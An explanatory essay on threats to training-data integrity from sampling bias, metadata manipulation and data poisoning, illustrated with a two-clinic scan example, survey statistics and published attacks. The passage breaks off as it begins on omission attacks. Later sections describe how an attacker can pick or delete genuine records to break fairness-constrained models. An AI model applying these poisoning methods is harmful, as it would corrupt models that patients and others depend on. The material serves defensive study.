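# Statistical bias and metadata manipulation as threats to training data integrity

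## What training data integrity means, and where sampling and metadata come in

Training data integrity means that the data used to train a machine learning model are what their collector intended: complete, unaltered and correctly described. It matters because the model learns its behaviour from examples, not from rules written by a programmer. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), a security analysis from Intel, treats this dependence on examples as something attackers can exploit, since someone who can change a training dataset at will can influence the model, though only indirectly.

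Data poisoning is deliberate interference with training data to change how the trained model behaves. The most obvious kind alters the examples themselves, for instance by adding a small mark to a picture. But a person can also corrupt a model without changing the content of any example. One way is to manipulate the sampling, so that every example is genuine but the model learns from the wrong mix of them. The other is to manipulate metadata, which is information about an example or a dataset rather than its content, such as a label, source, date, language, group, link, quality score or description. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues list labels separately from metadata when they break a dataset into its parts, but the two belong together for questions of integrity because a person can falsify either one without changing the example itself.

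Both kinds of corruption also happen with no attacker at all, and this makes them awkward to classify.

### Two clinics

In a hypothetical example, a developer is building a model to detect a disease in medical scans from two clinics. Each scan has a clinic tag (A or B) and a label (diseased or healthy).

| | Scans | Diseased | Share diseased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
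| Clinic B | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Both | 100,000 | 11,000 | 11% |

Assume that every tag and label is correct, and that the finished model will meet patients in this same mix.

Statistical bias is a systematic distortion that, unlike random error, does not average out as data are added. Suppose the developer estimates the share of diseased scans from a sample of $n$ scans. If the sample is drawn at random from the whole collection, the estimates scatter around the true share, $p$ = 11%, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. That is roughly 1 percentage point for 1,000 scans and 0.3 points for 10,000. If the sample is drawn only from Clinic A, the estimates scatter around 10%, and adding scans only clusters them more tightly around that wrong number. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, and a larger sample shrinks only the variance.

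With 1,000 scans, the one-point bias is about as large as the scatter, so it would be easy to miss. With 10,000, the bias is about three times as large as the scatter. Collecting more data makes this kind of bias easier to detect, provided someone has the true figure for comparison, but it doesn't make the bias smaller.

A training set is a skewed sample if its mix differs systematically from the population the model will serve. Clinic B's patients are a subgroup, a part of the data defined by some attribute, on which the developer can measure the model separately. Clinic B supplies 10% of the scans but 18% of the diseased ones, so losing it would do more harm than its size suggests.

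### One scan through the pipeline

Take a single scan of a diseased patient at Clinic B and follow it from the clinic to the model.

Sampling determines which scans reach the developer. This depends on which clinics signed an agreement, which years they searched and which patients a doctor sent for a scan. The process that selects the scans, whether accidental or deliberate, is called the selection mechanism. Metadata enters at the same stage, when the clinic's export software writes each scan's tag and date, and later steps generally use both without checking them.

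Next, a radiologist looks at the scan and records "diseased". This label is probably the scan's most consequential piece of metadata, since training treats it as the right answer. Choosing which scans to label is also a form of sampling, though a less visible one. Expert reading costs money, so the developer may send only some scans for labelling, and a model that learns from labelled examples is never trained on the rest.

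When developers filter a dataset by its metadata, the metadata determines which examples remain in the sample. Under a rule such as "drop scans with a quality score below 0.6", a wrong score can remove a good scan. Even if the scores are correct, the rule may change the mix of scans, for example by dropping more from Clinic B because its machine is older. Removing duplicates is also a kind of filtering, and it too changes how many examples of each kind remain. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, NCSC-NZ's 2026 guide to AI supply chains, recommends filtering to remove noise and poisoned content. It also recommends correcting uneven samples and duplicates, and warns developers not to introduce bias of their own in the process.

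The scan then gets a weight, which sets how much it counts. Training looks for the model settings $\theta$ that make the weighted average error small:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the content of scan $i$, $y_i$ its label, $w_i$ its weight, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the model's answer, and $\ell$ a measure of how far that answer is from the label. To make the two clinics count equally, the developer must give each Clinic B scan nine times the weight of a Clinic A scan, which raises the weighted share of disease from 11% to 15%. The program that assigns the weights reads the clinic tag, so a Clinic B scan tagged as Clinic A would get a ninth of its proper weight. Developers who follow the supply-chain guide's advice to favour real data over synthetic data also depend on metadata, because some field has to record which is which.

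In the formula, only $x_i$ is content. The label is metadata, the weight usually comes from metadata, and sampling determines which scans appear in the sum.

Before training starts, the developer splits the collection by sampling. Most scans go into the training set, and the rest form a held-out test set for measuring the finished model. The developer uses patient identifiers to avoid putting scans of the same person in both sets, and clinic tags to determine which test scans count towards the score for Clinic B. Both sets come from the same collection, so a scan that Clinic B never sent is missing from both.

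Finally, the training program loads the scans in small batches and adjusts the model slightly after each one. Sampling determines which scans share a batch and the order of the batches. In random batches of 32, about three scans on average come from Clinic B, and roughly one batch in thirty has none ($0.9^{32}\approx 0.034$). This variation is random error and largely evens out over many batches, but the effects of an order that somebody chose may not. Loading also depends on metadata, because the program finds each scan by a file name or a link. It may also read the clinic tag if the developer wants a fixed number of Clinic B scans in every batch.

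### How the 2025 joint guidance sorts the risks

The main government guidance on these risks is *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the national cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence contractors, owners of national security systems, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

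The agencies take their definition of data integrity from a US intelligence community lexicon, which defines it generally as the degree to which people can trust data because of its provenance, its lineage and its conformance with the rules that govern it. For data in motion, the lexicon has a narrower sense, the degree to which people can verify that nobody has changed the data unexpectedly. If Clinic B never sends a scan, the omission breaches integrity in the wider sense, which includes completeness, but not in the narrow sense, because the data that did arrive are unchanged.

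The sheet has three main parts, which cover the data supply chain, "maliciously modified data" and data drift (a change over time in the data that a deployed model receives). The NSA and its partners list five risks under "maliciously modified data".

| Risk | What the agencies put under it | Is there an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | Data poisoning in general, adversarial examples, extraction of private training data | Yes |
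| Bad data statements | Missing or faulty metadata | In one sentence |
| Statistical bias | Artefacts in the data, biased sampling or collection | No |
| Inaccurate information | False or misleading material that someone inserts on purpose | Yes |
| Duplicates | Unintended copies and near-copies | No |

The heading doesn't fit the list very well, because a dataset can contain duplicates or a sampling bias without anyone acting maliciously. The agencies acknowledge this in their introduction to the list, which mentions unintentional errors. Poisoning, meanwhile, appears in two places.

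Their account of statistical bias is mainly about faults in data collection. They ask organisations to audit training data regularly, make it representative, keep training and evaluation sets from overlapping, look for edge cases, and record biased outputs to guide corrections. They call data security one of the keys to mitigating bias, but they describe no attack that works by producing bias. The same entry also cites a US executive order against "ideological bias", which makes the term less clear, because a model can be statistically biased about the prevalence of a disease for reasons unrelated to ideology.

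The countermeasures are divided the same way. The agencies recommend anomaly detection against poisoning, but it looks for records that deviate from the others, so it can only work on records that are present. If someone withholds genuine scans, the audit and the check for representativeness are the useful measures, but the agencies list them under statistical bias, where a security team looking for attacks may not look.

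Metadata gets even less attention as a target. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman introduced the term "data statement" in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018) for a written description of a dataset that helps developers and users judge how far results will generalise, where they can properly deploy the software and what biases it might reflect. According to *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020), a paper on method in language processing, Bender and Friedman meant this documentation to mitigate preexisting, technical and emergent bias. Roughly, these are bias that already exists in society, bias that comes from technical choices, and bias that appears when people use a system in a setting it doesn't suit. For the two clinics, a data statement would record that nine in ten scans come from Clinic A and that the disease is twice as common at Clinic B. A hospital with patients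 like Clinic B's could then see that the model was trained mostly on scans of Clinic A's patients.

The agencies stretch the term to cover missing metadata of any kind, and nearly everything in their entry concerns absence. In a single sentence, they add that the AI system is also at risk if a malicious actor modifies the metadata, but they don't describe how such an attack would work. They tell organisations to keep metadata accurate and secured, but the validation they recommend tests whether it is complete and consistent. Such a test would catch a blank clinic tag but may well miss a Clinic B scan tagged "A".

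The agencies do not seem to have revised the sheet since publishing it. The NSA's document is version 1.0, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) says its web edition was published and last updated on 23 May 2025, and NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence (AI) data security* (2025) still carried that date in July 2026.

Some of the same agencies also worked on the supply-chain guide of March 2026, which comes from the NSA and seven partners, not including CISA or the FBI. The guide still refers readers to the 2025 sheet for data security, but its treatment of bias is blunter. For each risk, the agencies list the matching entries in a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They list five for data poisoning, but for "low-quality or biased data", NCSC-NZ and the others write "None (not an intentional attack)". The Australian Signals Directorate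 (2025) had used the same words in the original edition of October 2025. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists a new section on quarantining and testing outside data among its changes, but the entry on bias is unchanged.

NIST is revising its taxonomy. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a new draft published on 9 November 2026, focuses on attacks on agentic systems. NIST is taking comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

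### The same dataset by accident or by attack

Most biased data can reasonably be described as "not an intentional attack", but the phrase is a problematic category because bias can also result from an attack. A few lines after using the phrase, the supply-chain guide itself lists bias as one of the effects of data poisoning.

Some of Clinic B's diseased scans might never reach the training set. An upload might have failed, a quality filter might have rejected the scans because the disease makes them look blurred, or an employee who wanted the model to fail at Clinic B might have deleted them. If the same scans are missing in each case, the training files are identical, and the same training procedure will produce equally damaged models because the training error doesn't depend on why the scans are missing.

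Bayes' rule makes the point exact. For a dataset $D$,

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid D)}{P(\text{accident}\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid \text{attack})}{P(D\mid \text{accident})}\times\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{accident})}$$

The data are evidence about intent only through the first ratio on the right. If an attack and an accident were equally likely to produce the dataset, the ratio is 1, and examining the files doesn't change the odds. Sometimes the ratio is far from 1, since an upload failure, for example, is unlikely to remove only diseased scans. But the blur filter would remove only those scans, and a careful attacker has good reason to choose a pattern with an innocent explanation. The 2025 sheet gives a rule of thumb for telling drift from attack by how abruptly things change, but it is for systems already in operation.

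Evidence of intent therefore has to come from outside the dataset, from access logs, upload records and the history of the filter's code. The developer can restore the missing scans without this evidence, but needs it to decide whether to revoke someone's access or look for other damage by the same person. Even a good log may show only who raised the quality threshold and when, not whether that person was careless or meant to do harm.

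## How a skewed sample changes what a model learns

Training fits a model to the examples that arrive, whatever kept the others out. What the model learns therefore depends on how an example's chance of arriving relates to its content and its label. Econometricians call this problem sample selection bias, and Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, set it out in the terms of machine learning. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the examples that get in:

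$$P(x,y\mid \text{selected})=P(x,y)\cdot\frac{P(\text{selected}\mid x,y)}{P(\text{selected})}$$

Here $x$ is everything the model receives as input (the scan, plus the clinic tag if the developer supplies it) and $y$ is the label. $P(x,y)$ is how common such an example is in the population, and $P(\text{selected})$ is the share of the population that is selected. A kind of example with twice the average chance of selection is twice as common in the training set as in the population. If every example has the same chance, the fraction is 1 and there is no skew, even if the developer keeps only 5% of the population. A sample that includes 99% of the population can still be skewed if the missing 1% are all of one kind.

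### Selection by input, by label and by both

The model has to estimate the chance of disease given the input. The effect of selection is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease. Dividing the formula for diseased scans by the formula for healthy ones gives

$$\text{odds}(x\mid\text{selected})=\text{odds}(x)\times\frac{P(\text{selected}\mid x,\text{diseased})}{P(\text{selected}\mid x,\text{healthy})}$$

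The last fraction, the selection ratio, determines what happens to the learned rule.

If selection depends only on the input, the ratio is 1 and the correct rule stays the same. Suppose Clinic B loses half its scans regardless of diagnosis. The remaining 5,000 include 1,000 diseased ones, so the disease rate is still 20%. A model that receives the clinic tag can learn the same rule for Clinic B, though less precisely because it has fewer examples.

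This works only if the input includes whatever drove the selection. Zadrozny's example is a model that predicts a treatment's side effects. Doctors choose who gets the treatment, so the model's input must include the facts that guided their choice, even those with no direct bearing on side effects. In the clinic example, suppose the model receives no clinic tag and nothing in the image reveals the clinic. Losing half of Clinic B's scans then lowers the overall disease rate from 11% to 10.5%, and the model learns risks that are slightly too low for everyone.

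Some learning methods also become less accurate when selection depends on the input alone. Zadrozny tested four of them on Adult, a standard dataset of personal records, after making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training set as older people. The bias did less harm to logistic regression, which models the chance of a label directly, as the training set grew. Naive Bayes, which treats the input features as independent once the label is known, made more errors as the biased training set grew. More data lowered the error of a support vector machine, which fits a boundary between the two labels, but the error stayed higher than with unbiased training. A decision tree did well, although Zadrozny's analysis had suggested that the bias would harm it.

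The good result for logistic regression also depends on the model being able to represent the true rule. A model that is too simple cannot fit the rule everywhere, so it fits best where examples are dense. Selecting examples by their inputs changes which regions are dense, and therefore where the model fits best.

If selection depends only on the label, the ratio is the same for every patient. Developers often do this deliberately by discarding examples of the common label until the two labels are equally frequent. For the two clinics, that means keeping 11,000 of the 89,000 healthy scans. This multiplies every patient's odds by about 8.1, so a patient with a true risk of 11% gets a score of 50%. The patients' risk ranking stays the same, and anyone who knows the multiplier can divide it out.

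If selection depends on both, the ratio differs between patients and their order can change, so no single new threshold can correct the problem. Zadrozny holds that nobody can learn the right rule from such a sample without extra information that accounts for the selection and covers the excluded examples as well as the included ones.

### Deleting 1% of the scans

Suppose half of Clinic B's diseased scans disappear at random, and nothing else changes.

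| | Scans | Diseased | Share diseased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Clinic B, before | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Clinic B, after | 9,000 | 1,000 | 11.1% |
| Both, after | 99,000 | 10,000 | 10.1% |

The dataset loses 1,000 of its 100,000 scans, or 1%. The overall disease rate falls by less than a percentage point, but Clinic B's rate falls almost to Clinic A's, which nearly erases the clearest sign that the two clinics have different patients.

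The selection ratio is 1/2 at Clinic B and 1 at Clinic A. A model that can tell the clinics apart, from the tag or the look of the images, will learn half the true odds for every Clinic B patient. A Clinic B patient with a true risk of 60% has odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Half of that is 0.75, which corresponds to a risk of 0.75/1.75, or about 43%. If the hospital follows up patients who score above 50%, it will miss this patient and every other Clinic B patient whose true risk is between 50% and 67%, but it will still follow up a Clinic A patient at 55%.

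A model that could not tell the clinics apart would spread the damage across all patients. On average, the diseased scans now carry 10/11 of their former weight, so the patient with a 60% risk would score about 58% and stay above the threshold. In this case, a model that can tell the clinics apart does more harm to Clinic B because it has accurately learned the false difference between them.

The calculation also assumes that the missing half is a random half. If a quality filter removed the scans blurred by the disease, the selection ratio would be near 0 for blurred scans and near 1 for sharp ones. The model would learn that a blurred scan from Clinic B is almost certainly healthy. A held-out test set from the same depleted collection is unlikely to reveal this error.

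### Duplicates as extra weight

Duplicates also skew a sample, by giving some examples extra weight. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, point out that a weighted training set is equivalent to an unweighted one in which each example appears as many times as its weight. An example that appears three times therefore counts three times in the training error. The selection formula still works if an example's expected number of copies replaces its chance of selection in the numerator and the average number of copies is the denominator.

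Suppose that instead of a deletion, a faulty export sends each of Clinic B's 8,000 healthy scans twice. Clinic B now has 2,000 diseased and 16,000 healthy records, or odds of 1 to 8. These are the same odds as after the deletion, so the patient with a 60% risk again scores about 43%. The 2025 joint guidance lists duplicates and statistical bias as separate risks, but duplicates that fall unevenly across the data cause statistical bias.

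Duplicating every record equally adds no evidence. If the export doubled every scan from both clinics, the odds would stay the same, but a naive calculation would count each patient twice and underestimate the standard error by a factor of about 1.4.

### Why more data may not help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for the error that selection causes in an average. Take a population of $N$ members. Let $G$ be the quantity of interest, say 1 for a diseased scan and 0 for a healthy one, and let $R$ be 1 for members that are in the dataset and 0 for the rest. The dataset holds a fraction $f$ of the population. If $E$ stands for an average over the whole population, the average in the dataset is $E[RG]/E[R]$, and its error is

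$$\frac{E[RG]}{E[R]}-E[G]=\frac{E[RG]-E[R]\,E[G]}{E[R]}=\frac{\text{Cov}(R,G)}{f}$$

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. $R$ takes only the values 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Writing $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of $G$ and $\rho$ for the correlation between $R$ and $G$,

$$\text{error}=\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sigma$$

For Clinic B after the deletion, $f$ is 0.9, $\sigma$ is 0.4 and $\rho$ is −2/3. The product is −0.089, the fall from 20% to 11.1%.

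The identity holds however the members got into the dataset, as long as their recorded values are accurate. But nobody can calculate $\rho$ from the dataset alone, because $R$ is 1 for everything in it. The calculation also requires the true average, which has to come from another source.

A simple random sample of size $n$ has an expected squared error of about $\sigma^2/n$. Setting this equal to the squared error in Meng's identity gives the effective sample size, the size of the random sample that would do equally well:

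$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{f}{(1-f)\,\rho^2}$$

Meng applied this to the 2016 US presidential election. He roughly guessed that all the polls together had reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. By comparing a large online survey with the election result, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between planning to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it. These figures give an $n_{\text{eff}}$ of 0.01/(0.99 × 0.000025), or about 400.

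In a nearly tied race, the error is 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. The usual formula for a random sample of 2.3 million gives a standard error of about 0.03 points, so the estimate would be about 76 standard errors from the truth. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox. The sample drawn only from Clinic A was a small example of it.

Even a correlation of −0.005 matters when so few people respond. At an overall response rate of 1%, it means about 0.95% of Trump's supporters responded and about 1.05% of everyone else did. That is a relative gap of around 10%, which is plausible in a real survey.

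Very high coverage does help. Meng compares a dataset covering 80% of the population with a 1% survey that has a 60% response rate. The larger dataset estimates the population average more accurately unless its correlation between being included and the value being averaged is more than about 26 times the survey's. But a dataset that covers half the population and has a correlation of 0.05 has an effective sample size of only about 400.

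Meng's identity is about averages, and he leaves predictions for individuals to a sequel. It still applies directly to one part of training, because the training error for any fixed model settings is an average over examples. $G$ can therefore be the model's error on one example. Selection that correlates with this error makes some candidate models look better than they are, and adding more data selected the same way won't correct the comparison.

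### How far deletion can move an average

A correlation can't be larger than 1 or smaller than −1, so Meng's identity also limits how far deleting records can move the average. If someone deletes 1% of the records, $f$ is 0.99 and the average can move by at most $\sqrt{0.01/0.99}\,\sigma$, or about $0.1\sigma$. That limit holds whether a disk failure destroys the records or a person picks the worst possible ones to remove.

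A deletion reaches this limit only in the extreme case where all the deleted records share one value and all the remaining records share another. For yes/no quantities, Meng gives tighter limits that depend on how common each answer is. Deleting 1,000 diseased scans from the full collection of 100,000 lowers the overall disease rate by 0.9 percentage points, or about $0.03\sigma$, which is the most that deleting any 1,000 scans could lower it.

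Insertion has no such limit if the inserted values are unrestricted. Adding one record with value $v$ to $n$ records moves their average by $(v-\text{average})/(n+1)$. If a collection of 100,000 tumour measurements gains a single false entry of 10 million millimetres, the average rises by about 100 millimetres. The identity doesn't cover this entry because it was never part of the population. A range check would reject it, and restricting values to a fixed range limits the effect of insertion too.

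Cortes and colleagues proved a related result for trained models. It covers regularised kernel methods, which penalise complicated rules and include some support vector machines. For these methods, the model's error on any example changes by at most a constant times the total change in the training weights. Deleting 1% of the examples changes the normalised weights by a total of 0.02. The constant grows as the penalty weakens, so the guarantee is looser for a model that fits its data very closely.

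A limit on how far the overall average can shift gives little protection to a subgroup. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) reasonably points out that a 99% sample has almost no error even if the sampling was somewhat biased. But the missing 1% of the two clinics' scans is 10% of Clinic B's scans and 50% of its scans of diseased patients. An average can therefore shift by up to $0.33\sigma$ within Clinic B, and by up to a full $\sigma$ among its diseased patients.

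### Three surveys of vaccine uptake

The COVID-19 vaccination campaign provided an unusually good test of these ideas because officials counted doses while surveys asked people about vaccination. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The Delphi research group's survey, run through Facebook, and the US Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey were both very large. The third was a small online panel from Axios and Ipsos.

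| Survey | Responses per wave | Error in May 2021 | Random sample with a similar error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 | 17 points | about 9 people |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 | 14 points | about 13 people |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 | 4.2 points | about 140 people |

The last column is $\sigma^2$ divided by the squared error, with $\sigma$ at about 0.5. For the Facebook survey, the result agrees with Bradley and colleagues' estimate of an effective sample size below 10. A random sample of 250,000 would have had a margin of error of about 0.2 points. If there are about 255 million US adults, a correlation of only about 0.01 between being vaccinated and answering the survey would produce an error of 17 points.

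The CDC's counts also contain errors, and Bradley and colleagues allowed for them. But the counts would have to be very wrong to explain a 17-point gap.

The survey teams had already weighted their samples to match the population on traits such as age and sex, and the Census Bureau had also weighted for education and race. Weighting corrects the mix of people on those traits, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises if, among people of the same age, sex, education and race, the vaccinated are more willing to answer.

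*Big data, big problems (2021)*, a reply in defence of the Facebook survey, concedes the overestimate and agrees that size doesn't guarantee accuracy. But it argues that no single number can measure whether a survey suits every purpose, and that the correlation $\rho$ is a poor guide to how well a survey tracks trends. This is fair, because if a survey is 10 points too high every week, the changes from week to week are still right. But that holds only if the bias stays steady, which people also can't check from the survey alone.

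Evidence from other countries also suggests that a larger survey can be less accurate, and gives some reason to doubt that bias stays constant. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports an average error of 37% for the international edition of the Facebook survey, which had a median of 25,000 responses, and 14% for a survey with 2,700. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* covers 34 German surveys, whose errors ranged from 10.7 points too low to 17.8 points too high. Seven of the eight early surveys were too low, but among all 34, most of those with a significant error were too high. The surveys used different methods, so this change of direction doesn't prove that any one survey's bias drifted.

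### Correcting the sample with weights

If the developer knows each example's chance of selection, weights can undo the skew. The right weight is the inverse of the fraction in the selection formula:

$$w(x,y)=\frac{P(\text{selected})}{P(\text{selected}\mid x,y)}$$

Multiplying the selected distribution by this weight cancels the fraction and leaves $P(x,y)$. The weighted error on the selected examples then equals, on average, the error on the whole population. Statisticians call the method importance weighting.

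After the deletion at Clinic B, the overall chance of selection is 0.99. A diseased Clinic B scan had a 0.5 chance of selection, so its weight is 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. Every other scan has a weight of 0.99. With these weights, Clinic B's diseased scans count as 1,980 and its healthy ones as 7,920, which restores the clinic's disease rate of 20%.

Zadrozny demonstrated the method on records of charity donors, giving people on lower incomes a 0.3 chance of selection and people on higher incomes a 0.9 chance. The average donation in the full data was 15.62. Over 1,000 repetitions, the unweighted estimates were consistently too high, while the weighted estimates centred on 15.62 but varied slightly more.

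In practice, the developer has to estimate each example's chance of selection. Cortes and colleagues studied the common case in which a developer has a large pool of data from the right population but labels for only a biased sample of it. If 300 of the pool's 1,000 scans of some type have labels, the estimated chance of selection for that type is 0.3.

Cortes and colleagues compared several ways of weighting a skewed sample on nine prediction tasks. The true weights reduced the error on all nine, as did weights estimated by counting within groups of similar examples. Kernel mean matching, which chooses weights so that the sample's average features match those of the pool, did worse than no weighting on four of the nine. On a dataset of California house prices, the error was 0.395 with no weights, 0.360 with the true weights, 0.375 with the counted weights and 0.595 with kernel mean matching.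 The researchers picked biases for which the true weights helped most, so everyday gains are probably smaller.

Their method of counting requires that selection not depend on the label once the input is known, and the deletion at Clinic B breaks this condition. Suppose the developer has a list of all 100,000 scans, without their diagnoses, and notices that Clinic B is 1,000 scans short. Giving each remaining Clinic B scan a weight of 10/9 brings the clinic's total back to 10,000. But its diseased scans now count as 1,111, so the rate is still 11.1%. The weights correct the number of scans but not the false disease rate, much as the survey weights failed to correct the vaccination rate.

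Weighting also can't make up for a missing group. If Clinic B sends no scans, its chance of selection is zero, so the formula divides by zero, and there are no scans to weight. Zadrozny's proof excludes this case by assuming that every kind of input has some chance of selection.

Having very few examples of a group is almost as bad as having none. If only 10 of Clinic B's 2,000 diseased scans remain, reweighting makes each one represent 200, so what the model learns about disease at Clinic B depends on ten patients. Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, warn that reweighting suffers from large estimation errors when data are limited and the selection bias is strong. Meng's extended identity for weighted averages shows that uneven weights increase the error unless they also reduce the correlation $\rho$ enough to compensate. He sees little prospect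 of estimated weights bringing a very large dataset close to the quality of a random sample.

The developer may also not know the selection mechanism. After losing half its diseased scans, Clinic B would send 9,000 scans, 1,000 of them diseased. A clinic with a true disease rate of 11.1% that lost nothing would send the same files. The diseased scans need double weight only in the first case, but the developer cannot tell from the files which case applies.

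In *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization*, Vogel, Achab and colleagues (2020) call it unrealistic to assume that the weights are known, but they show how to derive them from information about the population in several common situations. If a reference sample showed that 20% of Clinic B's patients have the disease, the developer would double the weight of the diseased scans. This correction is right if the missing scans were a random half of the diseased ones. If the quality filter removed the blurred ones instead, doubling the weight of the sharp ones restores the 20% rate, but the model still has no blurred, diseased scans from Clinic B to learn from.

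## Attacks that choose, omit or reorder genuine examples

A failed upload or a badly set quality filter removes scans regardless of how their loss affects the model, but a person who controls the same step can choose records for their effect on it. In 2020 and 2021, researchers measured how much damage such choices could do when every example was genuine and correctly labelled. They tested attackers who could add records, others who could leave records out, and others who could only change the order in which the training program reads them.

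### Choosing which records to add

A bank employee who cannot forge loan applications may still be able to influence which real ones a model learns from. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of attacker in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*. In what they call adversarial sampling, the attacker picks records from a pool of genuine ones and adds them to the training set with their true labels.

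The attacker's problem has two levels, because the attacker picks the data but the developer's training program picks the model. If $D_c$ is the clean training set and $D_p$ the added records, the attacker wants

$$\max_{D_p}\;E\big[\ell(f_{\hat\theta}(x),y)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}L(\theta;\,D_c\cup D_p)$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training. On the left, the attacker looks for the additions that give the trained model the largest expected error on new cases. Solving this exactly would require retraining the model for every possible set of additions, so Chang and colleagues approximate the solution. They keep a rough copy of the model, add whichever record in the pool looks most damaging to that copy, update the copy slightly and repeat.

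They were mainly interested in models with a fairness requirement called equalized odds. A model satisfies it if, among people with the same true label, it makes errors equally often in each group. For the two clinics, the model would have to miss the same share of diseased patients at both, and raise false alarms about the same share of healthy ones. Developers often allow a small gap $\delta$:

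$$\max_{y}\Big|P(\text{error}\mid\text{Clinic A},y)-P(\text{error}\mid\text{Clinic B},y)\Big|\le\delta$$

Each clinic's error rate counts equally here, however few patients it has, so an attacker can have a large effect by adding relatively few scans to a small clinic. Suppose the model misses 10% of diseased patients at each clinic, which is 900 of 9,000 at Clinic A and 200 of 2,000 at Clinic B. The attacker adds 2,000 genuine scans of diseased Clinic B patients, all atypical cases that the model misses. These scans make up only 2% of the enlarged collection, so they would have little effect on a model trained without a fairness requirement. But they raise Clinic B's miss rate on the training data to 2,200 of 4,000, or 55%, and equalized odds doesn't allow a 45-point gap between the clinics.

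The model could close the gap by classifying more Clinic B scans as diseased. But that would raise Clinic B's false alarms, which also have to match Clinic A's. If the model can't learn the atypical scans, it may meet the requirement by missing more patients at Clinic A. Matching a 55% miss rate would mean missing 4,050 more people there.

The example also shows why the attacker picks scans from the smallest group with the rarest label. Adding 2,000 misclassified scans to Clinic A's 81,000 healthy ones instead would raise an error rate of 10% by only about 2 points.

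Chang and colleagues tested the attack on logistic regression models with two standard datasets. COMPAS has 5,278 records for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with race as the group attribute. Adult has 48,842 census records for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, with gender as the group attribute. The researchers report the same patterns on both datasets. The figures here are for COMPAS.

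The clean COMPAS training set had about 2,100 records. Records from the smaller racial group with the rarer label made up 7.2% of it, or about 150. An attacker with a 10% budget adds about 210 records, and in the strongest attack most of the added records belonged to that subgroup.

When the additions reached 20% of the clean data, the accuracy of the fair models fell close to the roughly 61% achieved by always predicting the more common label. Without an attack, an unconstrained model was 94% accurate. Adding randomly chosen records did little damage, even if they were hard to classify. Unconstrained models were noticeably more robust to the attack and misclassified nearly all the added records, which suggests that those records had little influence on them. A fair model with $\delta$ = 0.01 classified about 20% of the added records correctly when they equaled 10% of the clean data, and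 almost 40% when they equaled 20%, while its accuracy on the clean records fell.

The attack also undid the fairness the requirement was meant to provide. The table gives the gap in error rates on test data when the amount of added data equalled 10% of the clean data.

| Model | No attack | Random additions | Strongest sampling attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Equalized odds, $\delta$ = 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
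| Equalized odds, $\delta$ = 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Equalized odds, exact | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.53 |

The gap under attack grows as the requirement gets stricter, because training enforces equal error rates on training data whose contents the attacker has changed. One of the training methods that Chang and colleagues tested randomly changes some of a finished model's answers until the error rates match.

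The experiment probably overstates the attack's effectiveness, partly because of how the data was chosen. A model trained on the original COMPAS records is right only about 67% of the time, which leaves little accuracy to lose. To make the damage visible, Chang and colleagues removed the 40% of records that were hardest to classify from the training and test data, but they put those records into the attacker's pool, where they made up four fifths of the total. The attacker's records were real, but far less typical than the data the model otherwise learned from and was tested on.

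The other reason is that the attacker knew the clean training set, the type of model, the training settings and the fairness requirement. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) examined how much such knowledge helps, although its attackers invent records. It studied the LASSO, a regression method that keeps a few input features and sets the weight of the others to zero. One attacker sees the training set before adding records, while the other knows only the distribution the records come from. Deng and colleagues proved that the first attacker is stronger under certain conditions on the data. In some of their experiments, an attacker who knew 20% of the training set did little better than one who had seen none of it. If the same holds for genuine records, a bank employee who sees only one branch's applications could do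 less harm than Chang and colleagues measured.

### Leaving records out

An omission attack adds no records, but the attacker must be able to delete records from the collection or stop a supplier from sending them. *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (Barash, Farchi and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that aims to make the model misclassify one chosen test case while leaving its overall accuracy almost unchanged.

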